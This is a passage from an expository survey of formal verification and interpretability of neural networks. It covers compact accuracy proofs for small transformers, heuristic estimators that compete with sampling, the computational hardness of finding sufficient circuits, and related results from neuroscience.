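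$$\frac{e(m)c(m) + e(q)c(q) + e(a)c(a) + e(b)c(b)}{e(m) + e(q) + e(a) + e(b)}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters. This numerator is the average of the numerators for two simpler sequences, one in which both middle numbers are $a$ and one in which both are $b$. So if the network gives the right answer on both simpler sequences, it also gives the right answer on the original.

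The program only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which can be chosen in at most 262,144 ways. It also computes the tables of scores and lists once instead of running the whole network each time. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Its lower bound on accuracy averages 95.3 percent. The bound is below the network's true accuracy because one failure on a simple sequence disqualifies every sequence that relies on it, and because the program assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

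Shorter proofs bound different parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases, rather than checking every triple. As in interval bound propagation, this loosens the result because there may be no single input that produces all the worst cases at once. Suppose two parts both depend on a number $y$, and the second also varies slightly with another number $z$. The program can average the second part over $z$, add that average to the first part, and bound only the small remainder separately. This raised the bound of one proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

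### Proof length against tightness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof based on triples, and 100 shorter ones. The table gives the estimated number of arithmetic operations and the average bound for some of them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence (brute force) | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Triples of numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
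| Pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without the averaging adjustment | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Pairs, with a simplified direct contribution | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Pairs, with both simplified | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Pairs, with the cheapest treatment of the scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The first step down the table makes the proof four million times shorter but gives up less than five points of accuracy. The next step gives up 25 points and shortens the proof by a factor of 16. The simplifications after that hardly shorten the proof for a network this small, but they would matter more with a larger vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, roughly as many as in a language model, there are $10^{15}$ triples but only $10^{10}$ pairs.

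The advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which no computer could complete. The proof based on triples still gave an average bound of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

For a given type of proof, a more accurate description of the network gives a tighter bound. For example, several of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, and they gave tighter bounds on networks where that pattern was more dominant. But across all the strategies, more understanding goes with looser bounds, because the proofs that rely on more understanding are also shorter, and shorter proofs give looser bounds.

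### Small errors that compound

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its strongest pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with this pattern introduces very little error. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying them. Each simplification was also accurate, but the proof had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

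For example, suppose a layer has 100 inputs, each with an error of at most 0.001, and adds them up with weights of +1 or −1. If all the errors push the output in the same direction, it is off by 0.1. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the output is typically off by about 0.01. After a second layer of the same kind, the worst-case error is 10 and the typical error is 0.1, and after a third they are 1,000 and 1. Each layer multiplies the ratio of worst-case to typical error by ten. Multiplying the actual matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that work.

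Even in this one-layer transformer, a badly chosen bound can make the proof nearly useless. When Gross and colleagues used only a standard matrix decomposition to bound what was left over from the direct contribution, the accuracy they could prove fell from 63.3 percent to about 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Understanding the network better might not solve the problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors don't compound, because they happen to cancel, as random numbers usually do. If so, short proofs about deep networks could be hard to find even after researchers had identified every important mechanism.

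### Group operations and modular addition

Researchers have since tried the method on two other tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs receive two rearrangements of five objects and have to return the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

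The proof starts by building an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. For each input, it then compares the right answer's lead in the idealised network with how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger, the real network must also give the right answer. The explanation makes the idealised network symmetric, so a single run establishes its lead for all 14,400 inputs.

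Across 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, but a bound of 0 for about half, although the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation of how they worked. Excluding all networks that did not fit, the average bound was 91.7 percent.

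Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also turned an earlier explanation of the same type of network into a proof, but its bound was much worse, at 0 for every network. The researchers who proposed that explanation had tested it by altering the network's internal values and observing the effect on its output. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same tests on a network to which the explanation could not apply, the results still appeared to support it. A good bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than these tests are. Failing to get one is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be right and the proof clumsy.

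Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and return the remainder after division by 59. The networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, much like hours on a clock, so sums wrap around by themselves. For each of a few frequencies $k$, the hidden neurons approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

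which is largest when the answer $c$ equals $a + b$. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Since the slope of the curve has a known limit, the rectangles cannot miss the true area by more than a certain amount, and a program can compute this amount from the weights without running the network on any input.

In the network they examined most closely, the guaranteed bound on the error was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. Calculating the bound again requires assuming that the errors of neighbouring rectangles never cancel. The bound also covers only what the hidden layer computes, so it does not guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network.

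The networks in all three studies have a single layer and perform tasks with a known mathematical answer. Gross and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the approach can scale to larger models, and that this depends largely on whether mechanistic interpretability can scale.

### The same bounds from sampling

Plain sampling is very hard to beat for bounding an average. The proof based on triples gives a lower bound of 95.3 percent on accuracy. Running the network on 63 random sequences without a mistake gives the same bound at 95 percent confidence, and 432 sequences without a mistake reduce the chance that the bound is wrong to one in a billion. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, 25 sequences without a mistake are enough to match the proof's bound of 88.4 percent at 95 percent confidence.

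Whether sampling or the proof uses less compute on the small network depends on how one counts operations. The published estimate for brute force comes to about 8 million operations per sequence, and at that rate the 63 sampling runs use about 16 times as much compute as the proof. But the matrix multiplications in one run add up to fewer than 100,000 operations, and by that count sampling would use less compute. Both methods take well under a second either way.

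These proofs, like sampling, work poorly for rare failures. The networks fail on 0.08 percent of sequences, but the proof based on triples leaves 4.7 percent unproved, almost 60 times as many. A proof with a gap that large could not be used to distinguish a network that fails once in a million sequences from one that fails once in a hundred.

One advantage of the proof over 63 random runs is that it covers particular sequences. If users start sending a different mix of sequences, an engineer can work out what share of the new mix the proof covers. If an adversary chooses the sequence, the engineer can check whether the proof covers it.

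We may be able to replace random sampling with a fixed procedure without understanding the network. Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed in 1997 that if certain problems require exponentially large circuits, a fast algorithm can generate a modest list of inputs that represents all possible inputs well enough for any network of a given size. Averaging over this list would give the network's accuracy to within a percentage point. Most theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

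For now, these proofs are mainly useful for testing explanations of a network's mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade any proposed explanation by how tight a bound it gives and how short the proof is.

### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around compounding errors is to consider typical behavior instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has pursued this idea since 2022, when Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The paper proposes a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that estimates a quantity from its mathematical definition and assumes the quantity's parts are unrelated unless given an argument that they are related. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the estimate can move up or down in response to further arguments.

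A small network shows how such an estimate works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal inputs, and let

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

We can estimate the average of $y$ by assuming that the difference inside the outer ReLU is normally distributed. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.68, both of which we can calculate exactly. The resulting estimate is 0.329, which is 17 percent higher than the true value of 0.282. The difference isn't normal, since it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time.

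The same approximation is much more accurate in a wide network. With 50 neurons on each side of the minus sign, scaled to keep the variance the same, the sum is close to normal and the estimate is off by about 0.1 percent. Sampling would need about two million runs to be that accurate.

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 research update *Competing with sampling* sets a target for these estimators. Sampling a network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of its output. The "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an estimator be at least as accurate as sampling in the same time. The explanation need not make sense to a human. The estimator must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, which rules out explanations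 that simply contain the answer.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term the center hasn't formally defined. It must deduce its answer from the network's structure, so it can't rely on random samples or pseudorandom lists of inputs. Suppose it runs a network on 100 of the $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 every time, but its analysis of the structure suggests an average of 0. Extrapolating from those 100 inputs would give an estimate of 1, which would probably be right. A mechanistic estimator should instead output $100/2^n$, because the known structure gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

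### Random wide networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is the first published test of the principle on neural networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. The MLPs in the paper have random weights, as networks do before training, and the task is to estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

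The method extends the calculation above by tracking higher cumulants as well as means and variances. Higher cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a normal one. The third, for example, measures how lopsided it is. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates those of each layer in turn, without running the network. If it tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, its mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width grows.

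Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error $\varepsilon$, the method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments use ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method started to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations in matrix multiplications, but other steps take up most of the running time in the current code.

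The results are especially good for rare events. In one test, an event meant that a final value exceeded 3, and the algorithm used about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its typical error was below 30 percent. Plain sampling with the same compute would nearly always estimate zero, and it would need about six million runs to be as accurate.

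### What the estimate guarantees

The theorem about random networks gives an error averaged over all possible draws of the weights. By Markov's inequality, at most one random network in 20 has a squared error more than 20 times the average, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones. For any single network, the estimate may be too high or too low, and the theorem doesn't bound how far off it is.

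Sampling gives a stronger guarantee because only the inputs have to be random. The guarantee therefore holds even for a network that an adversary designed. The proofs by Gross and colleagues also hold for any weights and, unlike sampling, have no chance of error.

Training removes the randomness the theorem relies on, because it selects weights that work together. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried using their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights moved away from random values. They think an estimator for trained networks would need access to the training process to identify the structure training adds and treat the rest of the weights as random.

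Another obstacle is that the method needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which nobody has for the messages people send to a chatbot. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists both problems among those the center still has to solve. The work is unfinished even for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center invites the public to design better estimators for random networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which tracking more cumulants had stopped helping.

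## Finding a small part of a network that nearly reproduces its behaviour

The proofs in the previous section start from an explanation of how a network works. To find such explanations, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons that accounts for some behaviour. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even when the circuit only has to be right most of the time. A fast algorithm can find a circuit if the circuit is allowed to be large.

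### Kinds of circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the main terms with a toy network. It has two binary inputs and six units, and it outputs 1 when an odd number of its units output 1.

| Unit | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, otherwise 0 |
| $v_6$ | always 0 |

The units $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the whole network outputs $x_2$.

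A sufficient circuit is a subset of neurons that reproduces the network's behaviour when all the other neurons are switched off. The neuron $v_1$ is a sufficient circuit, and so is the pair $v_2, v_4$. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer neurons. The pair $v_2, v_4$ is minimal because neither neuron is sufficient alone, but only $v_1$ is minimum.

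Removing neurons one at a time is not enough to test whether a circuit is minimal. For example, the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ stops working if we remove any one neuron, but it still works if we remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together.

Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one known breaking point, which is a neuron whose removal from the circuit destroys the behaviour. This is a weak requirement. Removing $v_1$ changes the output, so the full set of six units is quasi-minimal even though $v_6$ does nothing.

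A necessary circuit contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so switching off its neurons disables every sufficient circuit. The smallest necessary circuits here are $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$.

A circuit can also be sufficient for some inputs and not for others. On the input (1, 1), $v_2$ alone gives 1, the same as the network. On (1, 0), it still gives 1, but the network outputs 0. So $v_2$ is locally sufficient for (1, 1) but not globally sufficient.

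### How hard the searches are

Adolfi and colleagues worked out the complexity of many such searches in ReLU networks whose final output is 0 or 1. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons for a given input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, since we only have to run it on that input.

The global version is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class one level above NP that covers questions such as "Is there a circuit that matches the network on every input?" Even a correct circuit does not quickly prove that the answer is yes, because checking it on every input is itself a hard problem. Most theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$ is larger than NP.

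We can quickly translate the local question into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that often handles large formulas well even though the worst case is hard. The global question cannot be translated this quickly unless the two classes are equal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers find circuits that match a network on a test set but fail elsewhere.

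| Question | On a given input | On all binary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit of at most $k$ neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Can removing at most $k$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
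| Which sufficient circuit, of any size, has a known breaking point? | fast algorithm | open |

The count in the second row would show how likely a search is to find a circuit. Many circuits make the search easier, but each one is then a competing explanation of the same behaviour.

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the running time is exponential only in some quantity that stays small. Parameterized complexity studies this possibility. Suppose a network has $n$ = 1 million neurons and we want a circuit of $k$ = 10 neurons. An algorithm that takes $2^k \times n$ steps would need about a billion, but one that takes $n^k$ steps would need $10^{60}$. A problem with an algorithm of the faster kind is called fixed-parameter tractable. W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm, under a widely believed assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

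Finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the network is shallow, its weights are small, it has few inputs and outputs, and the circuit is small.

The question about removing neurons from a chosen set is more manageable, because a set of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to switch off, however large the rest of the network is.

### From friendships to circuits

The NP-hardness proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains $k$ points that are all connected to each other. For example, if five people, A to E, have the friendships A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, the problem for $k=3$ is to decide whether three of them are all friends with each other.

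The corresponding network has 12 neurons. The input neuron always receives 1 and passes it to five neurons, one for each person. Each of the five friendships also has a neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the outputs of the two friends' neurons. It outputs 1 only if both are on. The output neuron gives 1 if at least three friendship neurons are on. In the full network, all five friendship neurons are on, so the output is 1.

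A sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for the neurons of only three people. Three people can account for three friendships only if they are all friends with each other, as A, B and C are. If A and B stop being friends, the full network still outputs 1, but any three of the remaining friendships involve at least four people, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons.

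In general, a clique of $k$ people exists if and only if the network has a sufficient circuit of at most

$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 2$$

neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore find cliques, which is NP-hard. The proof also explains why shallow networks don't help. The network always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, whatever the graph. The size of the circuit depends only on $k$, and finding a clique is W[1]-hard when $k$ is the parameter.

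The same network shows that the problem stays hard when the circuit only has to approximate the network's behaviour. The network's output is either 0 or 1, so allowing an error of 0.4 doesn't make the problem easier. An accuracy threshold doesn't help either, because a circuit's accuracy on a single input is either 0 or 100 percent. Finding the smallest circuit that is at least 90 percent accurate on given inputs is therefore NP-hard, as it is for any other positive threshold. This conclusion follows directly from Adolfi and colleagues' proof, although they do not draw it themselves.

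A low threshold can still make a particular search easy. For the inputs 0 and 1, the friendship network's correct outputs are 0 and 1 respectively. A circuit made of only the input and output neurons always outputs 0, so it is right on one of the two inputs and meets a threshold of 50 percent. Any higher threshold requires both answers to be right.

### Five approximations that do not help

Adolfi and colleagues also report that five kinds of approximation fail for the search for the smallest sufficient circuit. None of them loosens the circuit's performance. Two of them concern the circuit's size:

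- An additive approximation would always find a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the minimum, such as 10.
- A polynomial-time approximation scheme would come as close as we like in percentage terms. We could ask for a circuit at most 10 percent larger than the minimum, or 1 percent, and the method would be fast for each fixed percentage, though slower for smaller ones.

The other three allow the procedure to err or run slowly in some cases, but all are impossible under standard conjectures because the underlying problem is NP-hard.

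An additive guarantee would give an approximation scheme. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit within 10 neurons of the minimum size, and we wanted one at most 1 percent larger than the minimum. If the minimum is at least 1,000 neurons, 10 extra neurons are within the 1 percent. If it is smaller, we can try every set of fewer than 1,000 neurons, which would take impractically long but still only polynomial time in the size of the network. So ruling out approximation schemes also rules out additive guarantees.

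The proof that rules out approximation schemes leaves open whether a fast method could always find a sufficient circuit at most twice the minimum size. For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule out any fast method that always comes within a constant factor of the minimum size.

The result for sufficient circuits also depends on how one defines a circuit. The proof works only if every neuron in a circuit, apart from the input neuron, must receive input from another neuron in the circuit. This is because the proof uses networks in which some neurons switch on when they receive no input. Without the requirement, a circuit could keep these neurons and drop the ones that feed them, which would make it smaller than the proof allows.

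### Binary search for a breaking point

The search becomes easy if we look for a sufficient circuit with one known breaking point, rather than a small one. Adolfi and colleagues give an algorithm for this, based on an idea similar to one in Ramaswamy's 2019 work on biological circuits.

If we remove the neurons one by one, in any order, we start with the full network, which works, and end with an empty one, which does not. At some step, a working circuit must therefore lose one neuron and stop working. Binary search finds such a step without testing every step.

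Suppose a network has eight neurons and fails after we remove the first four. Then at least one of those four removals takes it from working to failing. The network still works with the first two neurons removed, so the third or fourth removal must do this. It also works with the first three removed. The remaining five neurons are therefore a sufficient circuit, and the fourth neuron is a breaking point.

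Each test halves the range. For a million neurons, 20 tests are enough, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The search works even if the behaviour disappears and returns several times as we remove neurons, because the range always starts with a circuit that works and ends with one that fails, so it must contain a step from a working circuit to a failing one.

The proof by Adolfi and colleagues requires the circuit to give exactly the same output as the network on the given inputs. But the argument uses only the fact that each test has a yes-or-no answer, so we can replace "same output" with "accuracy at least 90 percent". If the full network meets the threshold and the empty one doesn't, 20 tests find a circuit $C$ and a neuron $v$ in it such that

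$$\text{accuracy}(C) \geq 90\% > \text{accuracy}(C \text{ without } v).$$

Hadad and colleagues state the algorithm for any yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is good enough, including a test that limits the circuit's average error.

With a test set of 10,000 images, the search takes 200,000 runs of partial networks. We can also bound the circuit's accuracy on new inputs by drawing a fresh random sample for each test. If each sample has about 33,400 inputs, or 670,000 in total, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95 percent confidence that all 20 estimates are within one percentage point of the true values, so the circuit we find has a true accuracy of at least 89 percent.

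However, the circuit may be large. If the first neuron in the order is indispensable, every later test fails, and the algorithm returns the full network with that neuron as the breaking point. Removing seemingly unimportant neurons first may give a smaller circuit, but this is not guaranteed.

With an accuracy threshold, the breaking point may also matter very little. When the circuit must match the network exactly, removing the breaking point changes the answer on at least one given input. With a threshold of 90 percent, removing it might only lower the accuracy from 90.01 to 89.99 percent. If accuracy fell evenly from 90 percent to zero over a million removals, each neuron would account for less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but the algorithm would still identify one of them as the breaking point.

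Adolfi and colleagues think quasi-minimal circuits explain the mixed results of existing tools. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published a well-known method that removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits of bounded size in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many superfluous neurons and may not match the network on new inputs.

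### Circuits with certificates

A neural-network verifier can replace the test set. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit stays close to the network throughout a region of inputs. They call a circuit $C$ input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ in the region},$$

where $f$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around a batch of images. To check the condition, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single input and produces both outputs. The verifier then bounds the difference between the outputs as it would bound any other property.

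They searched for circuits by checking each component once and removing it if the rest still passed a test. One version of the test compared outputs on sampled images, and the other required a proof. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the components were neurons. For the other data sets, they were convolutional filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits for each data set. A circuit is "robust" if it stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

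| Data set | Size with sampling | Robust with sampling | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit found with proofs is robust by construction. The sampling version took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the region. The circuits found with proofs were only one to three components larger on average. Some of these extra components may be unnecessary, since a verifier can fail to prove a true bound.

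The result also depends on the values given to neurons outside the circuit. Setting them to zero is simple, but a neuron may never output zero in normal use, so researchers often use its average value instead. They call any such replacement patching. Hadad and colleagues also required the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every value that the outside neurons take over a region of inputs. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this condition, depending on the data set and method. Circuits found with proofs always met it and were about the same size, but each took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

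The search's guarantee about circuit size depends on whether adding neurons can break a working circuit. In the toy network, $v_1$ works alone but fails when $v_2$ is added. A test is monotonic if adding neurons to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, going through the neurons once yields a minimal circuit. Otherwise, even going through them repeatedly guarantees only that no single neuron can be removed, and this may take up to $n^2$ tests for $n$ neurons. For a million neurons, that is up to a trillion tests, compared with 20 for binary search.

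Accuracy thresholds are generally not monotonic, since adding a neuron can lower the accuracy. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined test of robustness to inputs and to patching is monotonic under certain conditions. The patched neurons must be allowed to take every combination of the values they would each take on the inputs being tested. If an extra neuron is then kept instead of patched, it only takes values that the proof for the smaller subnetwork already covers.

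A monotonic test also lets us prove that a circuit is close to the smallest possible. Suppose the full network fails the test if we remove neuron $a$, or if we remove $b$ and $c$ together. We call $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ blocking sets. Every working circuit must contain $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so it has at least two neurons. Finding more blocking sets can raise this lower bound. Computing the bound from the blocking sets is NP-hard, but solvers can often do it in practice. Hadad and colleagues looked only for blocking sets of up to three components. In some of their runs, the lower bound equalled the size of the circuit they had already found, which proves that no smaller circuit passes the test.

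These experiments used small image classifiers from the verification literature. Hadad and colleagues expect the approach to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

### Sufficient input features

The same questions apply to a network's inputs. A set of input features is sufficient for a decision if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. For a loan application, income and existing debt might be sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

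*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald, Hauch and Kutyniok, 2021) studies an approximate version in which the fixed features only have to preserve the decision with probability at least $\delta$ when the others are random. Deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features does this is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, which is probably much larger than NP. The extra difficulty comes from checking a proposed set. With a threshold of 95 percent, this can require distinguishing a probability of exactly 95 percent from one that is lower by a single input in $2^{100}$.

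This extra difficulty disappears if we allow a gap between the sets we accept and those we reject. For example, we might only need to distinguish sets that preserve the decision with probability at least 95 percent from sets that preserve it with probability at most 90 percent. About 2,400 random inputs are then enough to classify a given set with 95 percent confidence. The complexity falls to NP$^{\text{BPP}}$, which is essentially NP with randomised checking.

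The tolerance makes it easy to check a set, but finding the smallest one is still hard. For $d$ features and any fixed $\alpha > 0$, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the minimum unless P = NP. With 10,000 features and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 4,000. Returning all the features is off by a factor of at most 10,000, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee much better than that.

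### Building a smaller network from scratch

An engineer who only wants a smaller network can build a new one instead of using parts of the original. In the preprint *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Lee (2026) studies the minimum number of neurons a new network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given network within a tolerance. Computing this number exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single input.

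As in the proof for networks four neurons wide, the digits of a single number encode a truth assignment. Lee builds a network that outputs 1 on a tiny interval around each number that encodes a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is nearly 0 everywhere, so a network with no hidden neurons can approximate it closely enough. If the formula is satisfiable, any approximating network has to reproduce at least one narrow spike, which requires at least $d + 2$ hidden neurons for $d$ inputs.

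Lee measures the error by a kind of average over all inputs, which a narrow spike hardly affects, so the proof needs an extremely small tolerance. For a formula with 100 variables and a network with one input, the tolerance is $2^{-104}$, about $5 \times 10^{-32}$. If an average error of 1 percent were allowed, the new network could leave out these spikes, so the theorem does not show that the problem is hard at that tolerance.

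If the error is instead the largest difference on any input, the same networks make the problem hard at a tolerance of 1/2. The spike has height 1, so every constant output differs from the network's output by at least 1/2 on some input. Lee's theorem doesn't cover this case, but the construction is enough to prove hardness.

Adrian de Wynter takes a more practical approach in *An Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction* (2020), with an algorithm that chooses a network design, such as the number and width of its layers, from a list of candidates by weighing size, speed and error. For a large class of cases, it can come as close to the best choice as we like in polynomial time. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that one repeated type of layer accounts for most of the network and that the training error changes smoothly with the weights. The running time grows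 with the number of candidates, so the algorithm is practical for a few thousand designs but not for the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ neurons.

De Wynter and Daniel Perry applied the algorithm to BERT-large, a language model from 2018. The algorithm chose a design 5.5 percent of the original's size, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. They trained the smaller model and reported that it outperformed BERT-large on several language benchmarks.

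## Hardness results for biological neural circuits and what they say about trained networks

Neuroscientists looked for small circuits in brains long before anyone did so in trained networks. They silence chosen neurons in a living animal, often with optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light, and check whether a behaviour persists. In 2013 Flood and colleagues showed that suppressing a single pair of neurons in fruit flies eliminates certain feeding behaviours. Other experiments have found that some behaviours don't require a particular brain region. Some learned movements, for example, don't require the motor cortex.

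The first theorems on the difficulty of such searches also came from neuroscience. Some of them apply to trained networks, but the strongest do not.

### Sufficient circuits and vital sets

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, formulates the laboratory question mathematically. He assumes an animal with a fixed behaviour and a readout that classifies every trial as a success or a failure. The experimenter knows the complete wiring diagram, can record every neuron, and can stimulate or silence any of them.

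Biologists call a sufficient circuit a degenerate circuit. Their counterpart to a necessary circuit is a vital set, which contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit.

Silencing a vital set of neurons always abolishes the behaviour, but so can silencing a set that is not vital. Suppose neuron A triggers a movement, B blocks the movement, and C blocks B. Silencing C frees B, and the movement disappears. Silencing B as well brings the movement back, so C is not vital, because the circuit can work without it. *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits* (Ramaswamy, 2018) described the vital neurons as exactly those whose silencing abolishes the behaviour, which is true only if silencing more neurons never restores it.

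The 2019 paper poses six questions. Three require finding a sufficient circuit with $k$ neurons, a minimal sufficient circuit with $k$ neurons, and the smallest sufficient circuit overall. The other three require identifying the single neurons that are vital, counting the minimal vital sets of $k$ neurons, and finding one such set. Ramaswamy argues that anyone who comprehensively understood a circuit could answer questions like these quickly, and he proves that all six are NP-hard.

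The proof for sufficient circuits uses the clique problem, as in the previous section, but it relies on timing. The example has the same five people, with the friendships A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. Each person has a neuron, and friends' neurons excite each other. A sensory neuron makes all five fire once. A moment later, a neuron fires again if at least two of its friends' neurons have just fired. The motor neuron responds if all five neurons fire together or if three neurons all fire twice.

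The full circuit therefore works. If only A, B and C remain, along with the sensory and motor neurons, each of the three still has two friends, so all three fire twice and the behaviour occurs. If A, C and D remain instead, only C still has two friends, so only C fires a second time and the motor neuron does not fire. A sufficient circuit of five neurons exists if and only if three of the people are all friends with one another.

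Even if a brain consisted of separate modules, that alone wouldn't make the questions easy, because Ramaswamy's proof for counting minimal vital sets uses a circuit with $k$ modules side by side.

The paper overstates one conclusion when it claims that, unless P = NP, no method can always succeed with fewer than exponentially many experiments. The proofs rule out only methods that need polynomially many, so a method that needs an intermediate number, such as $n^{\log n}$, remains possible. The paper's claim would need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, such as the exponential time hypothesis.

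### A lifetime of experiments

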